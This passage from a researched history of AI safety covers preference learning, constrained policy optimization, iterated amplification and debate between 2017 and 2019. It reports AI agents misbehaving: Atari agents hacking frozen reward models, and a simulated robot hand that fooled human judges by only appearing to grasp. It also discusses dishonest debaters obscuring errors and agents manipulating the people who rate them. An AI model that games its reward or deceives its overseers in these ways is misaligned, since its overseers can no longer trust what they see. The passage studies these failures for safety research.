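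The paper's strongest result is how little human time the method needed. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. In an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of clips cover at most about half a per cent of the agent's 50 million steps. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Reducing the number of answers further would therefore not save much money.

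Christiano and colleagues also trained three behaviours that had no existing reward function. The hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars much of the time from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted its driving.

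OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. It multiplied backward rotation speed by a factor that depended on the robot's height and a few other quantities. The robot trained with this function did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained from human comparisons.

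The backflip is closer to the method's purpose than the benchmark tasks, where the contractors' instructions already contained most of the reward function. For the hopping robot, the instructions were to prefer the clip where it moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. An engineer could easily have programmed that rule. The benchmarks therefore show that comparisons can convey a known goal with little human effort, but they don't show much about whether comparisons work for goals that people find hard to put into words. For the new behaviours, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching videos. Amodei told The Register, in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

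### When the feedback stops early

In one set of experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, and the agents did badly. In Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

This happens because the early clips show only what a poor player does. A reward model fitted to them may learn that missing the ball is bad but learn little about how to score. As the agent improves, it reaches situations unlike those in the clips, where the model's predictions are unreliable. If the model overestimates the reward there, RL steers the agent towards those situations because they have the highest predicted reward. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon because people had chosen a bad reward, but the reward model in Pong could be wrong even if people judged the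 clips well, because nobody had judged the new situations.

The remedy is to keep asking people to compare clips while the agent learns. Once the endless rallies appear in the clips, people can mark them as worse than winning a point, which changes the reward model.

### Adding demonstrations

A year later, researchers from the two laboratories tested this remedy more thoroughly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They were responding to two weaknesses of comparisons, which convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour and depend on the agent doing something worth comparing. In a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and hard to reach, clips from early in training may all look equally bad.

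Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, using three to nine recorded games. Then they ran the usual loop with up to 6,800 comparisons. In some experiments, the software also paired early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and labelled the expert's as better. Most of the other labels were simulated.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The table gives average scores for the version with automatic labels and 6,800 simulated answers, and for the same kind of agent trained on demonstrations and the true score.

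| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than the true score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The comparison puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, because the answers covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agent received its score at every step. Ibarz and colleagues count the agents' play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The Breakout agent also beat its expert's average, but its results varied a lot between runs.

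The Seaquest agent controlled a submarine but never learned to surface for air. One reason is that a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10. The reward model therefore underrated the large reward for bringing divers to the surface relative to the small rewards for shooting enemies.

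Agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on simulated ones only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One cause was random mistakes, which made up 5% to 10% of the labels, though only Montezuma's Revenge was very sensitive to them. The other was that people tried to coach the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

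Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from their most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. It found behaviour that the frozen model rated very highly but that earned few points, so the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

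The researchers noticed the failure because Atari games keep a score. The method is meant for tasks with no score, where the rising predicted reward would have looked like success.

When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind. They concluded that continuous human feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. That is good evidence for Atari, where a person can usually tell from a clip that something has gone wrong.

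### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's 2017 post describes a case where human feedback rewarded the wrong behavior. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

More feedback of the same kind would have made this worse, because people were choosing the clips that fooled them. The reward model correctly predicted their choices and the agent correctly maximised the predicted reward, so the error was in the human judgement. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

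This is a single anecdote, and OpenAI does not report how often such things happened. But the researchers could fix the problem by drawing lines only because they had noticed that the hand was not holding anything. OpenAI conceded in its post that the algorithm can only be as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called the general problem scalable oversight, and OpenAI's researchers returned to it in 2018, when they considered tasks that people cannot judge without help.

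### What comparisons do for alignment

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a research programme. It divides the alignment problem between a reward model, which learns what to achieve, and RL, which learns how to achieve it. Researchers can then ask whether the reward model has the right goal separately from whether the agent pursues it well. They can also replace the agent with a more capable one without teaching the goal again from scratch, although the frozen Atari models show that the old reward model would need further feedback.

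The programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, which Leike and colleagues find plausible because networks already learn other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, as when someone who can't do a backflip recognises a good one. If both assumptions hold, one method could deal with side effects, cheating when nobody is watching and resistance to being switched off, since people would mark down any of these they saw.

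Leike and colleagues do not promise that the approach will work. They say its greatest weakness may be the uncertainty about whether agents can be kept from gaming the reward model. They also set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

Christiano later told Filan that he uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants. Preference learning trains a system to do what people approve of when they look at it. The two match if people can see everything that matters, as they mostly can in Pong. When people can't, as with the robot hand, the method may reward behavior that only looks right. Still, in 2017, a method that researchers could test, and whose failures they could study, was an advance. Companies later applied it to text. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as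 what developers use when there is no right answer to check, such as when deciding which of two poems is better.

### Harm during learning

Preference learning does nothing to limit the harm an agent causes while it is learning. People see only a tiny part of what it does, and only afterwards, so the factory robot would still have to run into somebody, or at least do something similar, before a person could mark the clip as bad. This did not matter in the 2017 experiments, because a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without hurting anyone.

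Leike and colleagues treat this as a separate challenge and give the example of a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. A better reward model helps only if it predicts correctly in situations the agent has never been in, and the Pong and Atari experiments show that reward models are unreliable in such situations.

A month after the preference paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues at Oxford and Stanford tried having a human intervene before the agent acted. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched an Atari agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. A network trained to imitate the person then took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate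 them, and one agent found a position on the screen where an earlier version of the blocker failed.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that lost points for causing a catastrophe but were not blocked from doing so. These agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent's network gradually forgot how bad a catastrophe was, and the agent had to cause another to relearn it. Blocking catastrophic actions avoids this problem but takes a lot of human attention. They estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year to protect an agent from falls in Montezuma's Revenge. *Parenting*, a later paper, combines human intervention with learning from preferences to address unsafe exploration.

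Even a reward model that rated every situation correctly would not set a limit on harm, because it gives a single number in which good and bad events offset each other. If it gives the factory robot 2 for a delivery and −1 for hitting a worker, the robot gains by hitting a worker whenever that secures one more delivery. People could teach the model a larger penalty, but they would have to guess how large. A designer who wants to cap the number of collisions needs to count them separately from the reward.

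## 2017: Learning under explicit constraints

In May 2017, a month before the preference paper came out, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that does count harmful events separately. The algorithm, CPO, trains a neural network to collect reward in the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, while keeping its expected cost J_C(π) at or near a limit d. It is supposed to respect the limit during training as well as at the end.

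Researchers already had several ways to train a policy under a cost limit. Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya published one in 2007, but it could not prevent a policy from becoming unsafe. A 2015 method by Yinlam Chow and colleagues eventually settles on a policy that meets the limit, but the policies it tries along the way may not. For self-driving cars, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided the problem by having a network learn only what the car should aim for, while a planner that did not learn chose a safe path.

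### A Berkeley project

All four authors listed Berkeley as their affiliation, and only Pieter Abbeel also listed OpenAI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Joshua Achiam's funding came from a secure technology research team supported by the US National Science Foundation. Siemens and Berkeley Deep Drive, an automotive research centre, also contributed. The paper's main example is an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or the factory, or hurt nearby workers, while learning to assemble a new product.

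Achiam was a doctoral student of Abbeel's with degrees in physics and aerospace engineering. On his personal website, *Just Josh*, he writes that he has mostly worked on safe exploration, which neither Amodei nor Christiano had trained in. He joined OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017, after the paper's release. He worked on safety research and became a full-time employee that December, according to *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* (techyes.pages.dev, 2026), a report on the legal battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

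CPO is therefore Berkeley work that its first author, Josh Achiam, brought with him to OpenAI. In techyes.pages.dev's *Josh Achiam described what it was like to work at OpenAI* (2026), he recalls that the company had about 50 people, most of them doctoral students or recent graduates, and compares it to "an extension of a graduate student lab". He remained a doctoral student at Berkeley until 2021.

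### Why trust-region methods take small steps

CPO builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that John Schulman, Abbeel and others published in 2015. Like other policy-gradient methods, TRPO alternates between collecting experience and adjusting the network to make actions with a high estimated advantage more likely. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s than after doing what its policy usually does there.

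These estimates are reliable only for policies that behave much like the current one. Suppose the factory robot normally drives slowly, and its data suggest that going slightly faster would earn more reward. After a large update, it might drive through doorways at speeds it has never tried and has no data on. Neural network policies can collapse after a bad update of this kind. The collapsed policy then collects the data for the next round, so the damage can last.

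TRPO therefore limits how far the policy can move in one update. It measures the distance by behaviour, because the same change to the network's parameters can make a large difference to what the agent does or hardly any. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as their choices differ. The rule is

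average KL divergence between new and old policy ≤ δ

where the average runs over the states that the old policy visits. The set of policies that meet this condition is the trust region. With δ = 0.01, a robot that turned left or right with equal probability could move to about 57% left and 43% right.

### How far one update can change return or cost

For any two policies, the old π and the new π′, the difference in expected return is exactly

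J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × average of A(s,a) over the states and actions of π′

where the advantages are those under the old policy, and the average gives later states less weight, in line with the discount factor γ. Unfortunately, an algorithm can't use this formula to choose π′, because it would need to know which states π′ visits before anyone has run it.

The practical substitute is to average over the old policy's states, for which there are data, and the new policy's actions. Call the result L for return and L_C for cost. Achiam and colleagues prove how wrong this substitute can be:

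J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L − 2γεD/(1−γ)²

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ L_C + 2γε_C D/(1−γ)²

D measures how differently the two policies act. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states the old policy visits. For the robot whose action probabilities changed from 50:50 to 57:43, D is 0.07. ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. ε_C is the same quantity for cost.

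The proof has two steps. It first bounds the substitute's error, which comes only from using the wrong states. This error is at most ε times the difference between the two policies' distributions of states, times 1/(1−γ) for adding it up over a whole run. The proof then bounds the difference between the distributions. Acting differently at one moment also changes which states come later, and the proof shows that this can make the distributions differ by as much as 2γD/(1−γ). Substituting this second bound into the first gives the error term. With γ = 0.99, each factor of 1/(1−γ) is 100, so together they multiply the error term by 10,000.

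Earlier bounds of this type used the largest difference between the policies in any single state. TRPO limits only the average difference, so those bounds did not really explain why it worked, and researchers had chosen its trust region partly by rule of thumb. The new bound uses the average difference. Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent one at about the same time.

An algorithm could use these bounds directly by picking the update with the best guaranteed return among those whose highest possible cost stays within d. If the first policy met the limit and all the averages were exact, no update would lower the return or break the limit. But the updates would be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the error term is 1,980 times D. Even if L_C were zero, a policy whose cost was 5 units below d could move a 50:50 choice only to about 50.25:49.75.

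CPO leaves out the error terms and relies on a trust region instead:

maximise L subject to J_C(π) + L_C ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

This allows much larger steps, but the cost can now exceed d if the estimate L_C is too low.

### The step that CPO takes

Solving even this problem exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters. Since the steps are small, CPO treats return and cost as straight lines near the current policy and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve. If x is the list of changes to the parameters, the problem becomes

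maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of return and cost, so gᵀx and bᵀx are the predicted changes in each. c is J_C(π) − d, the current cost minus the limit, and is negative when the policy's cost is below the limit. H is a matrix that describes how strongly parameter changes affect the agent's behaviour.

A case with two parameters can be worked by hand. Let H be the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0), c = −0.1 and δ = 0.02. Increasing either parameter raises the return equally, but increasing the first also raises the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius √(2δ) = 0.2.

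Without the cost limit, the best step goes straight along g to the edge of the circle, which gives (0.141, 0.141). This would raise the cost by 0.141, but the limit allows an increase of only 0.1. CPO therefore changes the first parameter by 0.1 and uses the rest of the circle's radius for the second, which gives √(0.04 − 0.01) = 0.173. The step (0.1, 0.173) has a predicted gain in return of 0.273, only slightly less than the 0.283 predicted without the limit.

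In general the solution is

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

where λ sets the length of the step and ν says how heavily to count cost against return. In the example ν is about 0.42, so an engineer who trained on the reward minus 0.42 times the cost would have got the same step. (The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the ½ in the trust-region condition, so it gives a shorter step for the same δ.) The table shows what happens for other values of c.

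| c before the step | Step | ν | Predicted change in return | Predicted c afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0 | +0.283 | −0.059 |
| −0.1 | (0.1, 0.173) | 0.42 | +0.273 | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 0.2) | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | 1.58 | +0.073 | 0 |
| 0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | none | −0.2 | 0.1 |

When the policy is slightly over its limit, as with c = 0.1, CPO can return to the limit and still gain some reward. At c = 0.3 the policy is too far over for any step inside the trust region to bring it back. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

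x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

In the example this is (−0.2, 0), which reduces the excess from 0.3 to 0.1. The next update can deal with the remaining 0.1 in the ordinary way.

A full round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy, for 50,000 or 100,000 time steps in the experiments, and the algorithm estimates g, b, c and H from the data.
2. The algorithm solves for x, or uses the recovery step if no x meets both conditions.
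3. It checks the proposed policy against the same data. If the estimated cost or the KL divergence is too high, it shortens the step and checks again.

For a network with 5,000 parameters, H would have 25 million entries, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with conjugate gradients, a standard method, instead of inverting H. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) later proposed an algorithm for the same constrained problem that needs only first derivatives.

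### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind "with guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The guarantee follows from the bound on cost. A trust region of size δ keeps D at or below √(δ/2), so after any update

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the last term is about 140. If the agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per time step, its total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100. For these values, even a policy that did harm at every step would therefore satisfy the guarantee.

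The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which raises the figure to about 560 for the same ε_C. Their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

The value of ε_C is assumed, and it is hard to measure because it depends on the worst of all possible states. But ε_C would have to be about 0.0007 to bring 140 down to 1. Shrinking the trust region instead is unrealistic, because with ε_C unchanged, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm solves its problem exactly and uses the true averages, while the actual program uses samples and linear approximations.

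CPO can still work well despite its weak guarantee. The same theory gives TRPO an equally loose limit on how much return it can lose in one update, yet in practice TRPO usually improves the return each time. The bound justifies keeping the average change in behaviour small, but only experiments can show whether the cost then stays near its limit.

### Circles, apples and bombs

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks designed to be easy to interpret. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running quickly around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the simplest agent, the circle is 30 units across and the strip is 5 wide. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps the agent inside the strip. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb.

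The experiments used three simulated bodies: a point that slides around, a four-legged robot called an ant, and a simple humanoid. All three ran in circles in the Circle task, but only the point and the ant gathered apples in the Gather task. The constraint limits in Circle were 5 for the point and 10 for the others. In Gather they were 0.1 for the point, or about one bomb in every ten runs, and 0.2 for the ant.

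CPO's approximations could let the cost exceed the limit, so the researchers added a safety margin. A second network learned to predict how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 time steps, and the algorithm added this probability to the cost. An agent approaching the edge of the strip thus starts to incur a cost before it crosses. They left the margin out for the point agent in Gather, whose runs last only 15 steps.

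TRPO, trained without a limit, exceeded the limit in every environment, so the limits conflicted with the reward. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five environments and kept it approximately there. For the point, it matched the limit almost exactly. The reported curves are averages over five training runs for the point and ten for the other bodies, and most show the cost with the safety margin included. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the margin, and adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining excess.

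The main rival was primal-dual optimization (PDO), also called the Lagrangian method. PDO trains on the reward minus ν times the cost, as CPO in effect does, but it adjusts ν gradually:

new ν = ν + α(J_C(π) − d), or 0 if that is negative

Here α is a learning rate. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Achiam and colleagues gave PDO the same trust-region steps as CPO, tried α = 0.001 and α = 0.01, and reported the results for 0.01, which worked better.

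PDO usually met the limit by the end of training but often went over or under it before then. The clearest case is the ant in Circle, which stayed approximately within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then its cost shot up. PDO reacts late because its formula changes ν slowly. If the cost jumped to 60 with a limit of 10, ν would rise by only 0.5 per update, and the ant would collect another 100,000 time steps of experience between updates. CPO recalculates ν at every update, so it can react at once.

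An engineer might try to avoid this by starting with a large ν. In the two environments with the point, Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000. PDO then stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. That starting value was rather extreme, so the result is weak evidence about more moderate ones. With α = 0.01 and a limit of 5, ν can fall by at most 0.05 per update, so it would need at least 20,000 updates to fall from 1,000 to zero.

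They also trained agents with a fixed penalty. For the ant in Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost was too weak, and the agent maximised its reward while incurring a very high cost. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. Some value in between might have worked, but an engineer would have to find it by trial and error, and failed trials on a real robot can do damage.

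CPO also needed tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, one setting used to estimate the cost gradient had to be below its usual maximum, or the algorithm overestimated the gradient and took unsafe steps. The researchers searched for a good value, then used it for every algorithm. CPO therefore still needs test runs, even though it removes the need to choose PDO's learning rate.

These were good results for 2017, since CPO kept the cost of fairly complicated simulated bodies near a chosen limit without earning less reward than PDO. But the evidence came from two simple tasks with one cost each, and the ranking of CPO and PDO changed when OpenAI tried harder tasks in 2019. Researchers at Google and DeepMind pursued the same goal with other methods. In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues aimed to restrict robots to near-safe policies during and after training.

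### What the designer still has to provide

The researchers wrote the cost function by hand in all of these experiments. For Circle, it is one line of code that checks whether the agent's position along one axis is beyond a fixed limit. The network that provides the safety margin is learned, but it is trained to predict states that the researchers have already marked as unsafe.

Writing the cost is easy when harm means leaving a strip or touching a bomb. But a designer of the factory robot could write a cost for hitting workers and forget to include blocking the fire exit. CPO would then keep collisions near the limit, and the robot might still park in front of the exit whenever that saved time. A badly chosen cost leaves the same kind of gap as the badly chosen reward in CoastRunners. CPO had no way to find out what should count as harm, and although preference learning could draw on human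 judgments, it had no way to cap harm.

The designer also has to choose the limit carefully, because agents trained with CPO tend to use all of it. An agent limited to one bomb in ten runs will hit about that many if doing so lets it collect more apples.

An agent trained with CPO still has to cause some harm before it can learn to avoid it. If a robot has never hit anyone, the estimated gradient b is zero. Small policy updates only make it less likely that the first policy to cause collisions will cause many.

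## 2018 and 2019: Tasks people cannot judge alone, and the move to language models

Preference learning works only if people can tell which of two results is better. They could do this for a backflip and, with some help, for the robot hand, but nobody can glance at two plans for defending a large computer network and reliably pick the safer one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

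If developers fall back on an easier measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, an agent might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In 2018 OpenAI's safety researchers proposed two ways to help people judge harder tasks. Both depend on arguments and explanations, which Atari agents and simulated robots cannot provide. In 2019 the team began to apply preference learning to text.

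### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person H trains an agent X to answer questions. H breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of X, and combines their replies into an answer. X then learns to give that answer directly.

The paper's main example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. H's snap judgement might be poor, and finding out how a design performs would take about ten years. So H asks X which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. X may be unable to answer these questions at first, but H can divide them further. The question about cost leads to one about construction, which can be approached by finding similar projects and working out how this one differs.

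Combining the replies involves value judgements, such as how much disruption a faster train line is worth. There is no separate reward function, so X has to learn these values from how H combines the replies.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the software records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second network, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions.
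3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns by supervised learning to produce the same answers without help.

At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help from it and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and so on. Each round of training breaks a question down only once, so nobody has to work through the full tree of subquestions.

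Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in the role of H. In one problem, X is given a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. For 40 shuffles, the program uses X to find the item's position after 20, then uses X again to find where 20 more shuffles would move it from there. The program can look up the result of a single shuffle, so it can work out two or three without X. X therefore learns those first, then four to seven, and eventually 32 to 63.

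Mistakes can build up. If X is right about 20 shuffles 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer for 40 shuffles is right only about 90% of the time. Each level has to become very reliable before the next one can.

| Problem | Decomposition steps the program had to supply |
|---|---|
| Work out one variable from 64 linked definitions | 6,000 |
| Follow an item through repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
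| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

X learned all five problems almost as fast as a network trained on the correct answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question. The network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. If people had to supply the training data, they could provide thousands of decompositions far more easily than millions of solutions.

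The experiments show that the training loop can be stable even though X learns from a target that depends on X. They leave open whether people can break up real problems, as the paper acknowledges. The paper argues that people can, because organisations often do better than individuals, and copies of X would be easier to manage than staff, since they have no careers or politics. The work doesn't have to be divided efficiently, as long as the team does somewhat better than one copy alone. The argument is plausible for transit planning, which people already divide among specialists, but less clearly so for problems where the hard part is seeing how everything fits together. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its "very early stages".

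### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed the other method five months before the amplification paper, though Irving, Christiano and Amodei had found it while trying to understand amplification better. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents can be copies of one network that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the network can answer questions without a debate.

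Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which the judge prefers. The first agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins, even though nobody has mentioned the beaches or the price. A strong player would have raised its best objection, so the failure of the passport objection is evidence that the others would have failed too.

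All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast program H, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

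| What H does | Formula | Problems this can solve | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question itself | H(q) | P | Copying human answers |
| Checks an answer x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Learning from human judgements |
| Judges a statement x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A debate with two statements |
| Judges a debate that can be longer for longer questions | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate in general |

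PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a problem. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169. She then has to say how many are in the lower half of the range. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is claiming 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A debate over all numbers of up to 300 digits, too many for any computer to go through, would take only about 1,000 rounds.

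The judge in this example has an easy job, but Bob has to know the right count for every range. The theorem allows this because it assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe their results only as analogies and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) described debates that the honest side can win with limited computing power.

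A dishonest debater can also exploit an honest opponent's limits by dividing a problem into many parts, exactly one of which is wrong, in such a way that neither side can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where, just as a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime although nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The paper's remedy is to let the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true, so that it does not have to find the faulty one.

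### Arguing over handwritten digits

AI systems in 2018 could not hold a serious debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the two debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the digit's strokes. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

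| How the judge's pixels were chosen | Accuracy with 6 pixels | Accuracy with 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| By debate, with a liar free to change its story | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| By debate, with a liar committed to one wrong digit | 88.9% | 85.2% |

For the last row, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted an image as a success only if the honest debater won all nine. The improvement is therefore real, even though the judge chooses between only two digits in each game. Making the liar commit in advance improved the results a great deal, especially with four pixels.

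The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. To show that a 5 is not an 8, a debater would want to reveal a blank spot where the 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow that. So small changes to a debate's rules can determine which lies succeed.

The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely. The experiment is good evidence that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well. It does not show that networks would learn to play this way. When debaters use words, their statements can also be false.

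### Can people judge a debate?

An agent trained to convince people may learn to mislead them. Irving and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They answer that ordinary RL agents can already learn to fool whatever scores them, and that in a debate the opponent gains by exposing the trick. But this helps only if the judge believes the opponent, and people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already like. A judge may also have to check a step in a proof without understanding most of the words.

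Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, replied that researchers should find out how good people are at judging without waiting for better AI. They suggested that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. It would lead a judge who changes their mind when somebody points out a bias to better conclusions, and a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed to worse ones. If so, debate works above some threshold of ability and makes things worse below it. Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above or below that threshold, and said it might differ from question to question.

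Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 35%.

Irving and Askell proposed running debates with people in all three roles. Two experts in some field would argue before a layperson about a question whose answer the experimenters knew, and one of the experts would be assigned to lie. Researchers could then look for unusually good judges, whom they call "superjudges", and test whether training helps. Irving and Askell compare this with research on forecasting, which had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and that brief training improves most people's predictions.

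They had already tried a few such debates informally, on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson watched the whole debate and decided that the liar was the honest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. One result proves little, but the expert's loss had nothing to do with the quality of the arguments. They let the judge ask questions in the next debate. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, the announcement on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell said that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers to continue this work.

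### Preference learning on text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Tom Brown, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model trained to predict the next word on web pages. They considered language necessary for debate and amplification. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says the motive was to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

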